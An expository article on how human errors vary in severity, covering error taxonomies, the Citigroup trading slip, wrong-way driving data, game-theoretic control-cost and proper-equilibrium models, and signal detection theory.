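# Human errors by severity: how attention to consequences shapes what people avoid getting wrong

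## What counts as an error, and how errors are sorted by severity

A human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended, or from what the situation required given the evidence available. Psychologists have collected slips of the tongue since the 1890s, and engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries estimate how often an operator will skip a step or turn the wrong knob. The psychologist James Reason, whose classification of errors much of the field has adopted, writes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, that the vast majority of errors have no consequences and that many go unnoticed.

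Typing errors are an example of the trivial kind. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) asked 168,960 volunteers to copy fifteen English sentences as quickly and accurately as they could. About one key press in sixteen was a backspace or a deletion. After these corrections, the copies still differed from the originals by 1.17% of their characters on average, or roughly eight characters per volunteer. Driving into oncoming traffic is a far more severe error. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fatal Wrong-Way Crashes on Divided Highways, United States, 2014–2023* (2026) reports 520 fatal wrong-way crashes on these roads in 2023, with 699 deaths.

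These two sets of figures can't establish whether grave errors are so much rarer than trivial ones because people take more care when more is at stake, or how much rarer they are for each chance to make one. The typing data include every wrong character that the volunteers left uncorrected, harmful or not, and a count of the key presses. The highway data include only the wrong turns that ended in a death, with no count of the ramps that drivers could have entered the wrong way but did not. The drivers were also often drunk. Over the ten years to 2023, about 60% of the wrong-way drivers in these crashes had a blood alcohol concentration above 0.12 grams per decilitre, at least 1.5 times the legal limit, so we learn little from them about how carefully a sober driver reads a sign. A fair standard for people or machines requires the missing numbers.

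### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that researchers have never settled on one definition of error. Hanover College's *Error* defines it as an act or omission that takes a system outside its tolerance limits, whatever the person intended. Reason instead defines it as the failure of a planned sequence of actions to reach its goal, when chance is not to blame. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's later book *A Life in Error*, repeats two of his examples. A pedestrian struck down by falling space debris has failed to cross the street but has made no error. A golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree and onto the green has the result he wanted but still played badly. The golfer's case matters here because sorting errors by severity requires counting those that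 turned out well.

The words "on the evidence available" cover the opposite case, a sound decision that turned out badly. A doctor has not erred if they give the treatment that the signs favoured and the patient dies of something the signs did not reveal. Reviewers find this hard to keep in mind. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of the US National Academies' report on medical error, *To Err Is Human*, describes hindsight bias, in which facts that nobody saw or understood at the time look obvious once people know how an event ended.

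Errors come in three types. A slip is a right plan carried out wrongly. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, drew on roughly 1,000 recorded incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and explained them by how people perform skilled actions. A practised person sets only the top-level intention, and stored routines, which Norman calls schemas, then carry out the parts, each starting when conditions match it well enough. In his example, the route to the fish shop is almost identical to his route home. He must activate a special routine for the turn-off, and if it is too weak when he gets there, he follows the stronger habit and drives home without fish. Norman leaves out errors in choosing goals and making decisions, since there the person does what he meant to do.

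A lapse is a forgotten step, as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended. Reason divides mistakes into misapplied rules, such as a physician using the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease, and gaps in knowledge, such as a junior doctor not knowing that kidney disease calls for an adjustment. Xiao and colleagues group lapses with mistakes as failures of planning, but Reason himself groups them with slips, as failures to carry out or remember a sound plan.

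These types do not indicate severity. A physician who means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg has made a slip, and the National Academies warn against equating "slip" with "minor", since patients die from slips as well as mistakes. The type does affect how likely people are to notice an error. People catch many slips as they make them, sometimes a moment too late, and Norman infers that the mechanism that monitors behaviour must be separate from the one that selects and executes it. Reason, quoted by Darby, considers mistakes much harder to detect because a person who makes one sees his actions match his plan.

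### Severity and luck

Severity is how much harm an error causes. Potential severity is how much harm it could have caused had nothing stopped it. The two often differ, because the result of an error depends more on its circumstances than on its psychology. Reason compares switching on the kettle instead of the toaster with the wrong movement of a control at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986. Both were slips, but the first causes mild embarrassment, while the second was a necessary part of the chain of events that destroyed a reactor, though it could not have done so alone. According to Darby's summary, the slip left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators then deliberately continued their test in violation of the safety procedures.

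In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The Trade's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* reports that the trader had typed the value into the field for the number of units. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, but the remaining $189 billion went to a program that sells large orders in portions through the day, and $1.4 billion of shares were sold in error. Fortune (2024) reports that the order went unnoticed for 15 minutes, cost the bank $48 million and set off a brief sell-off in which major European indices fell more than 4%. If the controls had blocked the whole basket, the trader would have retyped a number and few people would have heard of the error, whereas with no controls, the same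 keystrokes would have sent $444 billion of sell orders towards the market.

Wrong-way driving shows how widely the outcomes of one kind of error can vary. Between 2020 and 2025 the Washington State Patrol responded to over 8,300 reports of vehicles going the wrong way and to 57 fatal wrong-way crashes, according to the state's transport department, WSDOT (2025). That is about one fatal crash for every 146 reports. The ratio is rough. Several callers may report the same car, which would inflate the total, but the City of Detroit's *Installation of Tools to Prevent Wrong Way Drivers on Highways* (2025) notes that totals may also be too low, because drivers who correct themselves, or whom police intercept in time, are hard to track. Even so, most of these drivers evidently did not kill anyone, and whether they did depended partly on the traffic that happened to be on the road.

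Reason says that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume a "false symmetry" between cause and effect, and so to conclude that somebody made a huge mistake when people die. Often an ordinary absent-minded slip was enough to cause the disaster. People who judge an error by its consequences will therefore overestimate the carelessness behind disasters and underestimate it in the many identical slips that did no harm.

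Reason's own scale of outcomes starts with "free lessons", unsafe acts that did no harm but could have in other circumstances. Most safety workers would call these near misses, though that term also covers hazards that no error created. Above them he puts exceedances, in which performance strays towards the edge of safe limits (a landing approach flown too fast, for instance), then incidents, which are close calls serious enough to report, and finally accidents. Exceedances are plentiful but come with little explanatory detail, whereas accidents are the rarest of these events and investigators document them at length. A severity distribution, the number or share of errors at each level of severity, depends on which of these events its compiler collected and on whether the compiler sorted them by what happened or by what could have happened.

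### From opportunities to harm

An opportunity is an occasion on which a person could make an error of a given kind. The error rate is the number of errors, including any later caught, divided by the number of opportunities. Specialists in human reliability, who supply such rates for safety studies of industrial plants, call this fraction the human error probability. According to the National Academies' *Human Reliability Analysis*, they usually start with a generic rate for the task and multiply it by a factor for the working conditions. A factor below one means the conditions make people more reliable.

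An error rate depends on the unit chosen. If 1.17% of characters are wrong and the errors fall independently, nearly 6% of five-letter words contain one, so the same typist's error rate is about five times higher per word than per character. Drivers have almost no opportunity to start driving the wrong way along a highway with a median barrier, but they do at an exit ramp, and a rate per mile would hide this difference. The typing figure also understates how often the volunteers made errors, because they had already corrected most of them. It is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors they missed or left.

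The catch rate is the share of errors that the person or somebody else notices and corrects before they do harm. In a Massachusetts pilot scheme, cameras detect wrong-way drivers and set off lights and signs. Boston 25 News reports that 168 drivers turned round by themselves and 126 did not, a catch rate of 57% before any help from the police. Connecticut's transport commissioner claims nearly 80% for a similar system, in News 12 Connecticut's *Wrong-way driving detectors have saved ‘hundreds of lives,’ Connecticut DOT says*. Both figures describe drivers who had a warning, so they do not measure how often people notice unaided. Passengers may also help. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that 86% of wrong-way drivers in fatal crashes were alone, against 64% of the right-way drivers in the same crashes, and the gap remained after it adjusted for alcohol and age. Passengers may alert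 the driver, or people may simply drive differently in company, and crash records cannot be used to distinguish these explanations.

A barrier is anything outside the person that stops an uncaught error from doing harm, such as an interlock, a guard rail, or the automatic block on part of the Citigroup order. Flashing lights that prompt a driver to turn round count as catching, because the driver still has to notice them and act.

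These quantities multiply. For errors of potential severity *s*:

**Harmful events(*s*) = opportunities(*s*) × error rate(*s*) × [1 − catch rate(*s*)] × chance that an uncaught error does harm(*s*)**

The equation holds by arithmetic, provided that the catch rate applies to the errors people made and the chance of harm applies to the errors nobody caught. It doesn't explain why people err. Errors must also be sorted by potential severity before anyone looks at the result. Otherwise, a wrong-way crash that only dented a car would count as a minor error, and each category would mix errors with very different potential for harm.

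An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose over some period a person has 10,000 chances to make a trivial error and 500 to make a grave one, and the other factors are as follows.

| Factor (invented numbers) | Trivial errors | Grave errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.2% | 5 |
| Share not caught | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
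| Chance that an uncaught error does harm | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Harmful events | 50 | 0.03 | about 1,667 |

The person makes 100 trivial errors, catches half, and suffers 50 trivial harms. In the same period he makes one grave error on average. He catches nine in ten grave errors, and three in ten of those he misses cause harm. His record therefore contains 1,667 trivial harms for each grave one, but he is only five times less likely to make an error at each opportunity when the stakes are grave.

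Without any extra care, grave errors would have the same 1% error rate and 50% catch rate as trivial ones. If nothing else changed, the person would cause 0.75 grave harms, and trivial harms would still outnumber them by 67 to 1, entirely because grave errors have fewer opportunities and better barriers. A lopsided record therefore does not by itself show that people take more care when more is at stake. The same caution applies to the accident triangle, the familiar picture of many minor accidents beneath a few grave ones. Nor do more grave harms by themselves show less care, since someone whose job brings 10,000 grave opportunities instead of 500 will cause twenty times as many grave harms with the same care.

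Care affects more than the error rate and the catch rate. A driver who leaves the car at home after drinking removes an opportunity for error, and a firm that limits order size creates a barrier, in both cases because somebody thought about the consequences beforehand. To learn how attention to severity works, researchers have to measure each factor separately and then find out what changes it.

Experiments on stakes and models in which avoiding errors takes effort both address the error rate. Research on self-monitoring, second checks and safeguards addresses the catch rate and the chance of harm. Learning from consequences can change all four factors. Accident files, medication records and chess games differ mainly in how many of the four an observer can count.

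## Why costlier mistakes should be rarer: models in which avoiding error takes effort

Of the four factors, a person's care changes the error rate most directly. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what other people do, have worked out how far the error rate should fall as the stakes rise. The stakes are the difference in outcome between acting rightly and acting wrongly, as the person sees it. Lowering the chance of an error takes effort, time or attention, which economists call a control cost, and a sensible person will devote more of these to avoiding errors with worse consequences. This reasoning doesn't determine whether an error with consequences a hundred times worse should be a tenth as frequent, a hundredth as frequent, or so rare that nobody ever sees one.

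### Trembling hands

Mistakes entered game theory as a technical device. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only his own. Some of these equilibria depend on empty threats. A shopkeeper may deter a rival from opening next door by threatening to sell at a loss for years, and as long as the rival stays away, the threat is never tested. *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) excluded such equilibria by assuming that every player occasionally makes mistakes. If the rival might open the shop by mistake, the shopkeeper does better to plan a response that would not lose him money for years.

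Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, sets out the assumption formally. At each decision a player suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε. An unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the action, and every available action has some chance of coming up. If the player means to take action *c* with probability *s*(*c*), and the mechanism picks it with probability *σ*(*c*), he actually takes it with probability

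**(1 − ε) · *s*(*c*) + ε · *σ*(*c*)**

An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it remains as a limit when ε shrinks to zero. Neither ε nor *σ* depends on how much an error would reduce the player's payoff. Selten treated complete rationality as "a limiting case of incomplete rationality" (quoted in van Damme, 1991, *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*), and was not trying to describe how people err.

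Ignoring the cost of errors allows some strange beliefs. In a game adapted from van Damme, Anna can take a safe payoff of 2, or decline it and choose top or bottom. Ben chooses left or right without seeing what she did. Top gives Anna 3 if Ben chooses left and 1 if he chooses right, while bottom always gives her 0. If she declines, left gives Ben 1, and right gives him 2 if she chose bottom and 0 if she chose top. If Ben chooses right, Anna does best to take the safe 2, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. But right makes sense for Ben only if he thinks that, if Anna declines by mistake, she is at least as likely to choose bottom as top, even though bottom is always worse for her. Selten's definition permits this belief because the theorist may pick any *σ*.

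Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, introduced a stricter standard, proper equilibrium. His argument, in van Damme's restatement, is that a player will try harder to prevent a costlier mistake, which will therefore happen much less often. The definition starts from strategies that give every action some positive probability. Whenever action *a* would pay a player less than action *b*, allowing for the errors of everyone else, it requires that

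**probability of *a* ≤ ε × probability of *b***

A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε shrinks to zero. Every finite game has at least one, and every proper equilibrium is also perfect in Selten's sense. Ben's belief doesn't meet this definition, which requires bottom to be far less likely than top.

Myerson's ε is a ratio between the probabilities of two actions, whereas Selten's is an error rate. If the ratio is 0.01, the second-best action is at most 1% as likely as the best, the third-best at most 1% as likely as the second-best, and so on. Because only the ranking of the actions matters, an error that costs $101 must be at least a hundred times rarer than one that costs $100, and the same limit would apply if the worse error cost a million dollars. Myerson justifies this gap by the effort people make, but effort isn't part of his definition, so the definition can't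 explain why the gap should be so wide.

### Deriving the error rate

Van Damme added the effort of avoiding mistakes to the model in the 1980s. In a later version, van Damme and Weibull's *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (2000), the player chooses his own error rate, ε.

Suppose that acting rightly gives a person a payoff of *b* and that an error costs him *l*. If he errs with probability ε, he gets *b* − ε*l* on average. He also pays a control cost of δ·*v*(ε). The function *v* describes how much effort it takes to hold the error rate at ε, and δ is the weight he gives to effort compared with everything else at stake. Altogether he gets

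**b − ε·l − δ·v(ε)**

Van Damme and Weibull assume that a lower error rate always takes more effort, that each further reduction takes more than the one before, and that eliminating errors would take infinite effort. They also assume that when the person exerts no control (ε = 1), the first bit of care takes almost no effort.

Now let him lower his error rate by a tiny amount *h*. He saves *h·l* in expected losses. The extra effort costs him about *h*·δ·(−*v*′(ε)), where *v*′ is the slope of *v*, a negative number because effort falls as the error rate rises. The reduction is worth making as long as *l* exceeds −δ·*v*′(ε), so he should stop where the two are equal:

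**−v′(ε) = l/δ**

Each further reduction takes more effort than the last, so the left-hand side grows as ε falls. Exactly one error rate therefore solves the equation for each loss, and a larger loss gives a lower error rate. A person who minds effort more, perhaps because he is tired, has a higher δ and errs more often. A person takes no care if an error would bring no loss, and no finite loss makes him take perfect care.

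Numbers require a formula for *v*. Van Damme and Weibull's example is *v*(ε) = ε − ln ε, which has a slope of 1 − 1/ε. Putting this into the equation gives 1/ε − 1 = *l*/δ, or

**ε = 1/(1 + l/δ)**

With δ = 1, losses of 9, 99 and 999 give error rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and so expected losses of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The error rate falls almost exactly in inverse proportion to the loss, so the person loses about one unit per decision on average, whether a mistake would be moderate or disastrous.

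### How fast errors become rarer

This neat proportion comes from the logarithm. The function *v*(ε) = ε + 1/ε also satisfies all of van Damme and Weibull's assumptions. Its slope is 1 − 1/ε², so 1/ε² − 1 = *l*/δ and

**ε = 1/√(1 + l/δ)**

The same three losses now give error rates of about 0.32, 0.1 and 0.03. The error rate still falls, but only with the square root of the loss, so the expected loss rises from 2.8 to 9.9 to 31.6. A person like this takes more care when more is at stake, but if he meets opportunities for grave and trivial errors equally often, grave errors still cause most of his harm.

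The two functions differ in how much effort each further reduction in errors takes. With the logarithm, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% takes 2.2 units of effort, and cutting it again to 0.1% takes 2.3. With 1/ε, the first cut takes about 90 units and the second about 900. The logarithm roughly describes a typist who can halve his remaining errors each time he rereads the page. If each rereading catches a smaller share of the remaining errors than the last, his effort is closer to 1/ε.

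A much steeper decline comes from the logit rule, which gives the probability of an action as

**P(action k) = exp(u_k/λ) ÷ the sum of exp(u_j/λ) over all actions j**

Here *u* is the payoff from an action and λ is the amount of noise in the choice. With one right and one wrong action, the error rate is 1/(1 + exp(*l*/λ)), where *l* is the loss from choosing the wrong one. If λ = 1 and *l* = 9, the person errs about once in 8,100 decisions.

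| Loss if the error happens | Error rate, v = ε − ln ε | Expected loss | Error rate, v = ε + 1/ε | Expected loss | Error rate, logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 2.8 | 0.00012 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 | about 10⁻⁴³ |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 31.6 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

(δ = 1 and λ = 1 throughout.)

Even with more noise, the error rate under the logit rule falls steeply as the loss grows. With λ at about 4.1, the person errs one time in ten when the loss is 9, the same rate as with the logarithmic cost. When the loss is 99, he errs only about once in 31 billion decisions, compared with once in a hundred with the logarithmic cost.

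The logit rule has two quite different justifications. Economists call the first quantal response, after work by McKelvey and Palfrey in the 1990s. Random shocks disturb the payoffs each player acts on, and he picks whichever action then looks best. A shock that easily reverses a payoff difference of 1 will seldom reverse a difference of 9, so serious errors are rare even though the player tries no harder to avoid them. Liu and Maccheroni (2021) study how much the players need to know about the distribution of these shocks.

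The other justification is a control cost. Costain (2015), in *Control costs & bargaining*, notes that the logit rule also follows if more precise decisions take more effort and precision is measured by relative entropy. Relative entropy is how far the person's choice probabilities depart from a default, such as picking at random. In this model, serious errors are rare because the person puts effort into avoiding them. Baron, Durieu and colleagues (2003), in *Control costs and potential functions for spatial games*, also derived logit-like rules, following van Damme and Weibull's method.

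If a person's error rate falls exponentially as mistakes become more serious, the person could be taking more care when more is at stake, or could be equally noisy at all times. Any logit interpretation of chess errors is ambiguous in the same way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs some measure of effort, such as how long people take to decide.

A person who makes more errors can even be the one exerting more effort, so ranking people by error rate can make the harder worker look careless. When the loss is 999, the person with the cost function ε + 1/ε makes about thirty times as many errors as the person with the logarithmic one, but exerts about 30 units of effort beyond the level of no control, compared with about 6 for the other.

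Error rates also don't show how much people think is at stake. In the previous section's invented example, the person made trivial errors at 1% of opportunities and grave errors at 0.2%. If his control cost is logarithmic, he acts as though the grave error were about five times as bad as the trivial one. If it is ε + 1/ε, the factor is 25, and under the logit rule the grave error only has to be about 35% worse.

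Van Damme and Weibull could not have obtained the exponential decline from their own assumptions. When the error rate is plotted against *l*/δ, from zero to infinity, the area under the curve equals the total effort needed to go from no control to perfect control, because the curve is the slope of *v* with its axes exchanged. If perfect control takes infinite effort, as they assume, the area must be infinite too. A curve that falls like 1/*l* or 1/√*l* meets this condition, but an exponential curve encloses a finite area. For the logit rule with two actions and random choice as the default, the area is ln 2, so perfect control takes effort of only about 0.69λ, and a person with a great deal at stake will make nearly all of that effort. Whether grave errors become rarer in proportion to the loss they cause or practically vanish therefore depends on whether perfect control takes infinite or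 finite effort.

Rational inattention, a theory of how people spend limited attention, adds the effect of expectations. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that if a person pays for information in proportion to how much it reduces his uncertainty, he follows a weighted logit rule:

**P(action k) = P⁰_k · exp(u_k/λ) ÷ the sum of P⁰_j · exp(u_j/λ) over all actions j**

The weight P⁰ is how often he takes the action overall. Suppose that 99 occasions in a hundred call for the usual action and one calls for the exception, that either error brings a loss of 9, and that λ = 1. He still errs about once in 8,100 decisions on average, but on 1.2% of the exceptional occasions and only about once in 800,000 of the usual ones. Although the two errors are equally serious, he errs some 10,000 times as often on an exceptional occasion as on a usual one, because he seldom expects the exception. Grave hazards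 are often rare, so their rarity can offset much of the effect of the higher stakes.

### How often a person errs, and which error he makes

So far each decision has had one possible error. Van Damme and Weibull's model allows several, but the person chooses only how often he slips. The analyst fixes in advance the probability that a slip leads to each action, and *l* is the average loss under those probabilities.

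Suppose a pharmacist occasionally reaches for the wrong bottle. Nine in ten of these slips are harmless, with a loss of 1, and one in ten is dangerous, with a loss of 1,000. The average loss per slip is 100.9, so with the logarithmic cost and δ = 1 he slips in just under 1% of cases. If the loss from the dangerous bottle rises to 10,000, he slips in about 0.1% of cases. His extra care reduces both kinds of slip to about a tenth of their earlier rate per opportunity, so there are still nine harmless slips for every dangerous one.

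In one of their examples, Van Damme and Weibull assume that the less serious of two mistakes is more likely. Their equations do not imply this, because the analyst sets the ratio between the two mistakes' probabilities.

The ratio changes only if the person can guard against each error separately. If the effort of avoiding an error takes the same form for each one, the derivation applies to each, and losses of 1 and 1,000 give error rates of about 0.5 and 0.001. The logit rule has a similar effect because it ranks all the actions by their payoffs. Both models require the person to have some control over which error he makes.

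Norman's account of slips suggests that this control is often weak. The driver whose habit takes him home without the fish would presumably do the same if he had promised to fetch medicine, unless the promise made him pay more attention to the turn-off. For such slips, a model in which care changes how many errors people make and habit determines which ones seems more plausible than one in which people finely adjust the odds of every wrong action. Mistakes may be different, because a doctor choosing between treatments usually compares them and can notice that one would be disastrous if the diagnosis were wrong.

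### Why control costs do not give Myerson's gap

Control costs do not yield proper equilibrium, even though Myerson appealed to effort to justify his definition of it. With the logarithmic cost, the error rate for a loss of 99 is (δ + 9)/(δ + 99) times the error rate for a loss of 9. As control takes less effort and δ approaches zero, both error rates vanish, but their ratio approaches 1/11. With *v* = ε + 1/ε, it approaches about 0.3. Proper equilibrium requires the ratio to go to zero. Van Damme had already shown this negative result in 1983 with his earlier model.

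Van Damme and Weibull prove this for a wide class of cost functions, and their proof supports earlier work on how conventions form. In 1993 Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed how rare random mistakes can lead a population of players towards one of several stable conventions in the long run. Bergin and Lipman objected in 1996 that almost anything can happen in such models if the error rates in different situations vanish at different speeds. Under control costs they normally vanish at the same speed, so the earlier results hold. The exceptions are artificial, such as a cost function Van Damme and Weibull construct under which, at certain levels, doubling the loss makes the error rate collapse, but the curve between those levels is flat enough to keep the total area infinite.

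Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, disputes the role of control costs in this result and attributes the result to the assumption that players attend to their losses when they choose an error rate. This is a fair criticism of the model as an explanation of why people take care. Once a person knows the loss and responds to it, many cost functions will make errors with larger losses rarer, and the control cost mainly affects how much rarer.

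The logit rule produces Myerson's gap when the losses are fixed. The ratio between the two error rates is roughly exp(−90/λ), which goes to zero as the noise λ goes to zero. In a game, however, the loss from one player's error may depend on how often the others err. If that loss shrinks as fast as the noise, the ratio need not go to zero.

Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2017), in *Fall back proper equilibrium*, proposed a different foundation. They suppose that each of a player's actions has the same small probability of being unavailable, so the player ranks all his actions in advance and takes the first one available. If each action is unavailable 1% of the time, he takes his first choice with probability 0.99, his second with probability 0.0099 and his third with probability 0.000099. He does best to rank them by payoff, so each worse action is a hundred times less likely than the one above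 it, as Myerson wanted. Kleppe and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this kind is proper, and that in two-player games the two definitions select the same equilibria.

The repair works mathematically, but the repaired model no longer describes errors. A driver who takes the third-best road because the best two are closed has made the right choice in the circumstances, and making it required no effort at self-control. Each step down his list is also the same size whether the next action is slightly worse or much worse, so the model reflects severity only through rank.

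*Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) uses neither effort nor unavailable actions in its model. It gives each player an ordered list of beliefs about what the others will do, in which later beliefs matter only when earlier ones leave a tie. The model can consistently treat one mistake as infinitely less likely than another, but it describes what players believe about mistakes and doesn't explain how people avoid them. Of these approaches, only control-cost models connect the size of a loss with the effort a person makes. They support a weaker claim than Myerson's, that errors that cause larger losses are rarer by a factor that depends on the task.

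### Knowing the loss

Van Damme and Weibull acknowledge that their model makes strong assumptions about rationality. The player errs only because avoiding every error would take too much effort. He knows how much he would lose from an error in each situation and how much effort each error rate requires, and he works out the best balance without any effort.

The first of these assumptions matters most for grave errors. Suppose that an error would cause a loss of 999 but the person expects a loss of 9. With the logarithmic cost and δ = 1, he chooses an error rate of 0.1 instead of 0.001, and his expected loss is about 100 instead of 1. The trader at Citigroup may have made this kind of misjudgment by taking only the care appropriate to the order he meant to place. If the person instead expects a loss of 999 when the true loss would be 9, he wastes about 4.5 units of effort to avoid an expected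 loss of less than 1. The model predicts that error rates will follow the losses people foresee. Where people cannot see which of two similar actions is dangerous, the dangerous one should be no rarer than the harmless one.

The loss a person should expect from an error also depends on what might stop it from doing harm. Van Damme and Weibull describe a game in which one player's error hurts him only if the other player errs too. As avoiding errors takes less effort for both, the second player errs less often, which gives the first less reason to be careful. However small that effort becomes, the first player still makes the wrong move a substantial part of the time.

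The effect on safety again depends on the shape of *v*. Suppose that a colleague begins to catch 99% of a person's errors, each of which would have caused a loss of 999, and that the person knows this. His expected loss per error drops to about 10. With the logarithmic cost, he lets his error rate rise from 0.1% to 9.1%. One in a hundred of these errors gets past the colleague, so the rate of harm falls only from 10 to 9.1 per 10,000 decisions, and almost all the benefit of the check is saved effort. With *v* = ε + 1/ε, his error rate rises from 3.2% to 30%, and the rate of harm falls by about 90%. Under the logit rule, he practically never erred before, and the check makes harm more frequent, at about one case in two million decisions. These figures assume a perfectly selfish and well-informed person, who takes less care as soon as it benefits him. Someone who does not know about the check,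 or who is careful out of habit, would keep his old error rate, and the check would prevent 99% of the harm.

The models also assume that trying harder reduces errors. Van Damme and Weibull allow a person to reach any error rate above zero if he tries hard enough. But if fatigue, poor lighting or a confusing control panel keeps his error rate above 1% whatever he does, then an error that loses him 999 units will lose him about 10 units or more per decision on average, and raising the stakes further will make him more anxious but no more accurate. The assumption is also doubtful for mistakes in the strict sense. The junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for a lower dose can check the arithmetic three times and still give the wrong amount. He would have to put his effort into finding out what he does not know, and he has little reason to do so while the plan looks sound.

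## How stakes change care and the choice of which way to err

The control-cost model describes how often a person makes an error, but many decisions can go wrong in two opposite ways. A doctor reading a scan can overlook a tumour or see one that isn't there, and an airport screener can let a knife through or search a harmless bag. When the stakes rise, either of them can look more carefully, which takes extra effort but makes both errors rarer. They can also raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which takes no extra effort but makes misses rarer and false alarms more common.

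### Trading costly errors for cheap ones

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, describes the trade-off between misses and false alarms. An observer has to decide whether a signal, such as a tumour or a knife, is present. A miss is a failure to report a signal that is there, and a false alarm is a report of one that isn't. The observer's evidence is a quantity *x*, which tends to be higher when there is a signal, but random variation makes the two cases overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the observer can tell them apart. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before saying yes.

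Suppose that correct answers cost nothing. If he says yes, his expected cost is the probability that there is no signal, given *x*, times the cost of a false alarm. If he says no, it is the probability that there is a signal times the cost of a miss. He should say yes whenever no would cost him more on average, and by Bayes' rule this happens when

**P(x | signal) ÷ P(x | no signal) > (odds against the signal) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)**

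The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, and the right-hand side is the best criterion.

Suppose *x* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 without a signal and 2 with one, so that d′ = 2. The likelihood ratio is then exp(2*x* − 2). If signals are present half the time and both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is a ratio of 1, which corresponds to *x* = 1, halfway between the means. The observer then misses 15.9% of signals and raises false alarms on 15.9% of occasions without one.

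If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion drops to 0.1, or *x* = −0.15, which is less evidence than he gets on an average occasion with no signal. He then misses 1.6% of signals and raises false alarms on 56% of the other occasions. His overall error rate rises from 15.9% to 28.8%, but his expected loss per decision falls from 0.87 to 0.36, counting a false alarm as one unit. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, he should miss about one signal in 2,000 and raise false alarms on 90% of the other occasions.

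The observer's eyesight and effort are the same throughout. Someone who counted all his errors would conclude that he had become less reliable, while someone who counted only his misses would probably think him very careful. Signal detection theorists and most people who keep records count all his wrong answers as errors, although strictly most of them are not, since he did what the situation required on the evidence available.

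The odds can cancel the effect of the stakes. If only one occasion in a hundred has a signal and a miss is still ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 99 × 0.1 = 9.9. Even a perfectly alert observer should then miss 56% of signals. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, varied the odds by showing students screens of 100 balls and telling them beforehand how likely it was that 47 of the balls were red rather than 53. They offered $10 for the right answer on a question they would later draw at random. As the probability of 47 rose from 50% to 85%, the students mostly gave the answer that was the better bet and showed little sign of ignoring the odds. Both errors cost the same in this experiment, so it tests only the part of the rule about odds.

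### Smoke detectors and error management

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applied this reasoning to the body's defences in 2001 and called it the smoke-detector principle. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn toast because they could die if it stayed silent in a fire. Nesse argued that fear, fever, pain and vomiting work the same way. Suppose that being caught by a predator is a hundred times as bad for an animal as running away. It should run whenever the chance of a predator exceeds about 1%, even though 99 of every 100 flights on evidence that weak will be unnecessary. Nesse also concluded that doctors can usually suppress a defence such as fever without harm because the patient does not need it, but that occasionally the patient does.

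Martie Haselton and David Buss extended the argument to judgement in 2000, under the name of error management theory. If one of two errors did more damage to people's chances of reproducing over evolutionary time, natural selection should have biased their judgement towards the other. Haselton and Buss used this to explain why men read more sexual interest into women's behaviour than women say is there. That evidence is weak on its own, because it depends on women reporting their intentions accurately. In an experiment published in 1998, the psychologist John Neuhoff was able to compare people's judgements with a physical measurement. His listeners thought that a tone growing louder changed more than a tone fading by the same amount. This error gives people an early warning of anything approaching, but also causes some needless alarm.

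Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson objected in 2010 that when one error does more harm than another, this justifies cautious actions but not false beliefs. A driver fastens his seat belt without expecting to crash, and the observer who says yes on weak evidence may know that there is probably nothing there. Neuhoff's listeners could have heard both tones accurately and still been quicker to dodge the louder one. Error management theorists therefore have to explain why selection would distort perception when a lower criterion for action would have the same effect. The objection does not affect the signal-detection rule, which concerns only what people should do.

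### Buying accuracy with time and effort

The observer can also improve d′ by looking repeatedly. If each look gives him independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of the number of looks, so raising it from 2 to 3 takes 2.25 times as many looks. The table compares this with changing the criterion, again with signals present half the time and misses ten times as bad as false alarms.

| Observer | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Expected cost per decision |
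|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, criterion 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.87 |
| d′ = 2, criterion 0.1 | 1.6% | 56.0% | 28.8% | 0.36 |
| d′ = 3, criterion 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.37 |
| d′ = 3, criterion 0.1 | 1.2% | 23.2% | 12.2% | 0.17 |

Lowering the criterion reduces the observer's losses about as much as looking more than twice as long, and it takes no extra time. Once the criterion is lowered, looking longer mainly reduces false alarms, from 56% to 23%, while misses fall only from 1.6% to 1.2%. Because misses are the grave errors here, a record of grave errors alone would barely show his extra care.

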